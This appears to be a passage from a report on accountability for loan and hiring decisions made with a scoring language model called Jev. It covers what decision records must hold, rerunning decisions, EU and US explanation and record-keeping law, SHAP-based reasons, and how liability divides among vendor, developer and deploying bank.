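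*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A model cannot be the actor because it has no money to pay damages and no duties to breach. Accountability for its output therefore has to rest with an identifiable person, company or agency that a court can order to act.

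A bank can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, it could publish a clean audit every year while sending refusal letters that contain no reasons.

### What the record of one decision must hold

*To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) includes a request to Jev and most of the response, which together contain about half of what a decision record needs. The request is to rate how enthusiastic a restaurant review is. It identifies the model only as "jev-1.13", while the response includes the dated version, "jev-1.13-20260917". Jev returned probabilities of 0, 0.51 and 0.49 for the three levels and a rating of 1.48. Averaging the levels using those rounded probabilities as weights gives 1.49. Because someone who recalculates the rating later may get a slightly different number, the organisation should store the response exactly as it arrived.

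The other half concerns what the organisation did with the response. The table applies this to the van loan.

| What to store | In this case | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact input | the text of the form, bank statements and note, as the program sent it | nobody can tell whether software cut off a page |
| Question wording | "Will this applicant repay the loan?" | a rerun may ask something else; on one test, rewording moved Jev's accuracy by 24 points |
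| Option set, descriptions and order | yes, no | some models answer differently when the order changes |
| Model version | the dated version from the response | a rerun may use another model |
| Probabilities | 0.71 for yes | nobody can see how close the case was |
| Threshold and program version | 0.80 | 0.71 could mean approval or refusal |
| Action and time | loan refused, letter sent | nobody can connect the number with what happened to her |
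| Human review | none | the bank could later claim that a clerk decided |

If a clerk reviewed the file, the record should include what the clerk saw, whether the score was visible from the start, and whether the clerk could overrule it. Without those details, "reviewed by staff" could mean twenty minutes of reading or one click.

Storing all this costs almost nothing, but it creates an archive of people's bank statements. The bank has to protect that archive and delete each file once the deadline for complaints has passed.

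### From the record to a rerun

Suppose the bank's letter said it turned the applicant down because her debts were above its limit of 40% of income. She complains, and a clerk retrieves the record. The clerk first resends the stored request, unchanged, to the same version of the model, then changes one thing at a time, sending each version of the request ten times and averaging the answers. The numbers in this example are invented.

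| What the clerk sends | Average probability of repayment | Result at 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the file as stored | 0.71 | refuse |
| the file with debts at 35% of income | 0.72 | refuse |
| the file with the note in formal English | 0.83 | approve |
| the file with both changes | 0.84 | approve |

Identical requests to Jev have differed by about 0.012 on average, so the change of 0.01 from lowering her debts could be chance, but the change of 0.12 from rewriting the note is too large to be chance. The program would have refused her even with debts well below the limit, so the reason given in the letter made no difference.

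The rerun shows that the bank refused her because of how she writes, and a manager now has to decide whether the bank is willing to defend that reason. If people who learned English as adults tend to write this way, the bank may also have a discrimination problem, which it can check only by reviewing many other files.

### When the model has changed or gone

This test works only while the clerk can access the model that made the decision. Jevals recorded the examples in *What is Jev?* (2026) on version 1.13.0 in September, and Netlify's *TypeSafe Jev 1.14.0 Now Available in AI Gateway* announces version 1.14.0. Havinga found that the two versions answer some questions about people quite differently.

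Suppose the clerk can use only the newer version, and it gives the unchanged file 0.82. The bank would now approve the loan, which may be all the applicant wants. But the clerk can no longer find out why the old version returned 0.71, because there is no way to separate any effect of the note from the effect of the update. Every rerun should therefore start with the unchanged file. If the vendor has withdrawn the old version altogether, the record still proves what the bank did, but nobody can test why the model gave that answer.

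A US lender could face this problem in court. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Act's implementing regulation generally requires lenders to keep small-business applications for only 12 months and consumer applications for 25. The lender could lawfully have deleted the file, and the vendor could have retired the model, long before the applicant sues.

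One remedy is a contract that requires the vendor to keep the dated version available for as long as applicants can sue. A cheaper one is to run the tests on the day of the refusal, while the model certainly still exists, and store the results with the record.

The bank could also run a model on its own computers. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, shows how to make a crude one from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. A company that keeps the model file can rerun a decision ten years later if it also keeps the software used to run the model, since an update to Ollama changed some models' answers. Tahir warns that without further training, such a model's probabilities may not match how often its answers are right. For that reason, a bank would probably do better to download Clef.

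### Complete records that are empty or false

Brandes considers a record sufficient if it is true and lets someone who was not there explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work it out again, and challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these uses. The entries in the table on the van loan answer the questions about what material the bank considered and what resulted. They leave out why the matter was in doubt, what the refusal does not establish, how long it holds, and where the applicant can complain. Another lender that saw "refused" might think the applicant had failed to repay a debt, when it means only that one model returned 0.71.

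A record can be well formed and still be inadequate or false. Software can check that every field exists and that the dates are consistent, but a person has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. Checking whether they are true requires evidence from outside the record. The decision itself may still be wrong, and a sufficiently specific record is valuable in that case because it lets someone find the mistake.

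To show how little a format check detects, Brandes planted a single defect in each of 164 copies of three invented records. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. Those numbers depend on which defects Brandes chose, so they do not estimate how often real errors get through. Two constructed examples are more informative. In one, a record passed the format check even though all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions were empty. In the other, Brandes changed a split decision to a unanimous one, and the false record passed the format check and three stricter checks.

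Real records have similar faults. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and platforms send a version of each statement to a public database. Brandes examined 25 database entries, one per platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, a language model did the first round of grading, and the statements that users receive may contain more. But a bank that adds a compulsory "reason" field to its own system should expect some entries that don't explain the decision.

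An outsider with access to the same version of a decision model can confirm part of its record by rerunning it and checking the recorded 0.71. A rerun can't show whether a senior clerk read the file, so an auditor would have to compare that claim with something the clerk did not write, such as the log of when staff opened the documents. This precaution is reasonable because, in a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues altering or falsifying records. One said that staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

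### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

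A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having its own staff formally make the decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment about a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract.

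How much a decision model's score influences a bank's decisions therefore matters more than whether a clerk signs the letter. If clerks confirm 990 of every 1,000 refusals, the bank probably draws strongly on the score. But the clerks might also have examined each file and agreed, so the record of their review is important.

*SCHUFA* did not settle what the person can learn, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

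The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It does not have to hand over source code or exact formulas, as the law firm Inventa notes, and a formula alone would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

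A bank that uses Jev could not meet this standard by writing "0.71 is below 0.80", because that gives her nothing to dispute. But the clerk's rerun is close to the Court's suggestion, and the bank can do it without knowing how Jev works internally, so the vendor's secrecy is a weak excuse. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. An Austrian law that generally ruled out access in such cases conflicts with the GDPR, as datenschutz-notizen explains.

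The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. Providers must build these systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act does not list what the logs must contain, so an organisation could comply without storing the wording of the question. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to overrule it, and must be aware of automation bias.

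These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. When they can start using this right is less clear, because Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the Omnibus postponed but covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are inside that chapter. Until December 2027, someone refused credit in the EU can rely more safely on the GDPR.

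### What an American lender has to tell her

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score, so "the model returned 0.71" is not a sufficient reason. The requirement covers both consumers and small businesses, but a lender may tell a small business only that it has a right to the reasons, so the business might have to request them.

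According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender's reasons must describe the factors it actually considered. It cannot leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to the decision. If the tone of the note decided the case, the bank has to tell the applicant. The bank would probably stop sending notes to the model to avoid that embarrassment.

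The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision. In 2023, it added that lenders may not pick the nearest item from the sample form if that item is inaccurate. In 2026, the Bureau adopted a rule, proposed in November 2025, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. If the model marks down immigrants' notes without anyone intending it, the Bureau would therefore no longer treat the pattern itself as a violation. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, so it does not depend on the Bureau's circulars, and applicants can sue lenders themselves.

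### Whether a ranked list of factors is enough

Suppose the bank runs SHAP on the van loan, gets a ranked list of words, and turns the top entries into a letter. Lenders have a good argument that this meets the duty, because the commentary does not require a particular method of choosing the reasons. It describes an acceptable method for traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who narrowly passed, and reports the largest shortfalls.

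For example, an applicant has 12 points for debts, 30 for income and 8 for years at her address. People who just passed averaged 25, 38 and 10. Her shortfalls are 13, 8 and 2, so debts come first. If the total score is the sum of the points $f_j$ for each factor $j$, the SHAP value measured against the same group is

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\bar f_j,$$

where $x_j$ is her data on factor $j$ and $\bar f_j$ is the group's average. For debts this is $12-25=-13$. SHAP therefore produces the same ranking as the method in the commentary, and it would be odd to accept one and reject the other.

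The argument is weaker for a model whose score is not a sum. A decision model reads a whole text, and the effect of one sentence can depend on another. In Delaunay's test, adding up the effects of words explained very little. The list may still identify important words, but "gonna" and "van" are not reasons for refusing a loan. Someone at the bank has to translate them into reasons, and could easily turn "informal language" into "insufficient information about the business", which is more familiar and sounds more acceptable. Different methods also produce different lists, so a lender could pick the one that looks most respectable.

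The 2022 circular did not forbid post-hoc methods, but it noted that they only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. That position seems right. With a decision model, the bank can at least attempt the check by rerunning the file, and the letter citing debts would fail that test. A reason that passes is much better supported than a position on a list, though a court could still find it too vague.

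Administrative law is stricter about when reasons must be given. An American court reviewing a government agency's decision considers only the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones, according to a 2020 Supreme Court judgment that Brandes quotes. This rule doesn't bind private banks. If a benefits agency used a decision model and stored only a score, a court might treat an explanation worked out after the claimant sued as a new reason and disregard it.

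### Hiring audits and state rules

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a bias audit of any automated hiring tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The audit must be independent and no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published ratio is very low.

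A rejected applicant learns that the employer used a tool, but not why it scored them low. Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Colorado has passed laws that go further towards giving individuals reasons for decisions. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI would have given people an explanation of an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal to a human. The legislature postponed that law and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, which keeps versions of these rights and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

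California's privacy regulator has set the same date for businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. These businesses must tell people beforehand, explain the logic and the outcome on request, and let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human. The rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace a human decision. A business falls outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the result, so a clerk who approves every score would not count. Much of the data held by banks is exempt because a federal law covers it, so the rules matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

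Since October 2025, separate California rules on employment discrimination have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. That suits a slow dispute much better than the AI Act's six months.

### Who answers for the refusal

Several companies may have contributed to the refusal of the van loan. The vendor trained the model. A developer, perhaps at a software firm, wrote the question and set the threshold. The bank bought the system and refused the loan. Each can blame the others, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A fair division of responsibility starts with what each party could have changed.

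| Party | What it controls | An example of its fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | training, versions, documentation | it changes the model without telling customers |
| Developer | question, options, input, threshold | it asks something the model is known to do badly |
| Organisation that acts | whether to use the system, staffing, letters, appeals | it refuses people with no way to correct mistakes |

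Developers bear a large share of the responsibility for errors. TypeSafe AI's documentation warns that Jev cannot compare dates, as Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) points out. A developer who asks Jev whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past 12 months has ignored that warning, so an error would be mostly the developer's fault. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) describes seeing people leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking that it suits their task, and the vendor is hardly responsible for that either.

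The vendor is responsible for disclosing what only it can know. When Jev came out, Botmonster Tech found no public benchmark scores and no model card (a document describing a model's training, tests and limits). Researchers have since measured a good deal about Jev from outside, but a bank still cannot find out whether its training included past lending decisions.

Vendors' terms mostly place responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, as reproduced by Practice Source, prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review", including credit, employment, housing, insurance and essential government services. A new version replaced it on 20 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), its rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties, and customers who break the rules may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*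 (2026), which covers text-writing models, has separate requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals.

Such terms give the vendor grounds to cut off a reckless customer, but the applicant is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. A cursory check may also be enough to meet a requirement for "human review". The list of sensitive areas is still useful to a bank's staff, because a bank that automated its refusals under the 2025 policy would struggle to claim it had not been warned.

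TypeSafe AI's *Terms of use* (2026), which apply to the company's website and not to the Jev service, show how one-sided such documents can be. TypeSafe AI gives no warranty, may change or close the site without notice, and can require users to cover its costs if their misuse leads someone else to sue it. If a bank accepted similar terms for the model itself, it could lose the version it needs for its defence and have to pay the vendor's legal bills.

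But a contract between two companies does not decide whom the applicant can sue. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes, argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They were writing about a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. Google both made and deployed that system, so the ruling does not settle who is liable when one company makes a system and another deploys it. The decision against Air Canada comes closer to that situation, since the tribunal held the airline responsible without finding out who had built its chatbot.

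The AI Act can shift responsibility further towards the bank. A company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, can become its "provider" under the Act. Once the postponed duties apply, the bank would then be responsible for testing, documentation and logging, as well as for its own use of the system. This makes sense for decision models, because Jev becomes a credit-scoring system only when someone asks it about repayment.

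Vendors may sometimes be liable for discrimination when customers use their software to make decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing a company whose software screens candidates for many employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent and could be directly liable for discrimination. The judge did not find that the software discriminated. The theory fits a vendor that supplies a ready-made screening product better than one that sells a general model and doesn't see customers' questions in advance.

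From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability also treat software as a product. A patient injured because a defective model misclassified an emergency might be able to claim from the model's maker. The loan applicant could not claim under these rules, because they do not cover purely financial losses. Her claim is against the bank. Whether the bank can recover anything from the developer or the vendor will depend on its contracts and on whether its records show which of them caused the 0.71.
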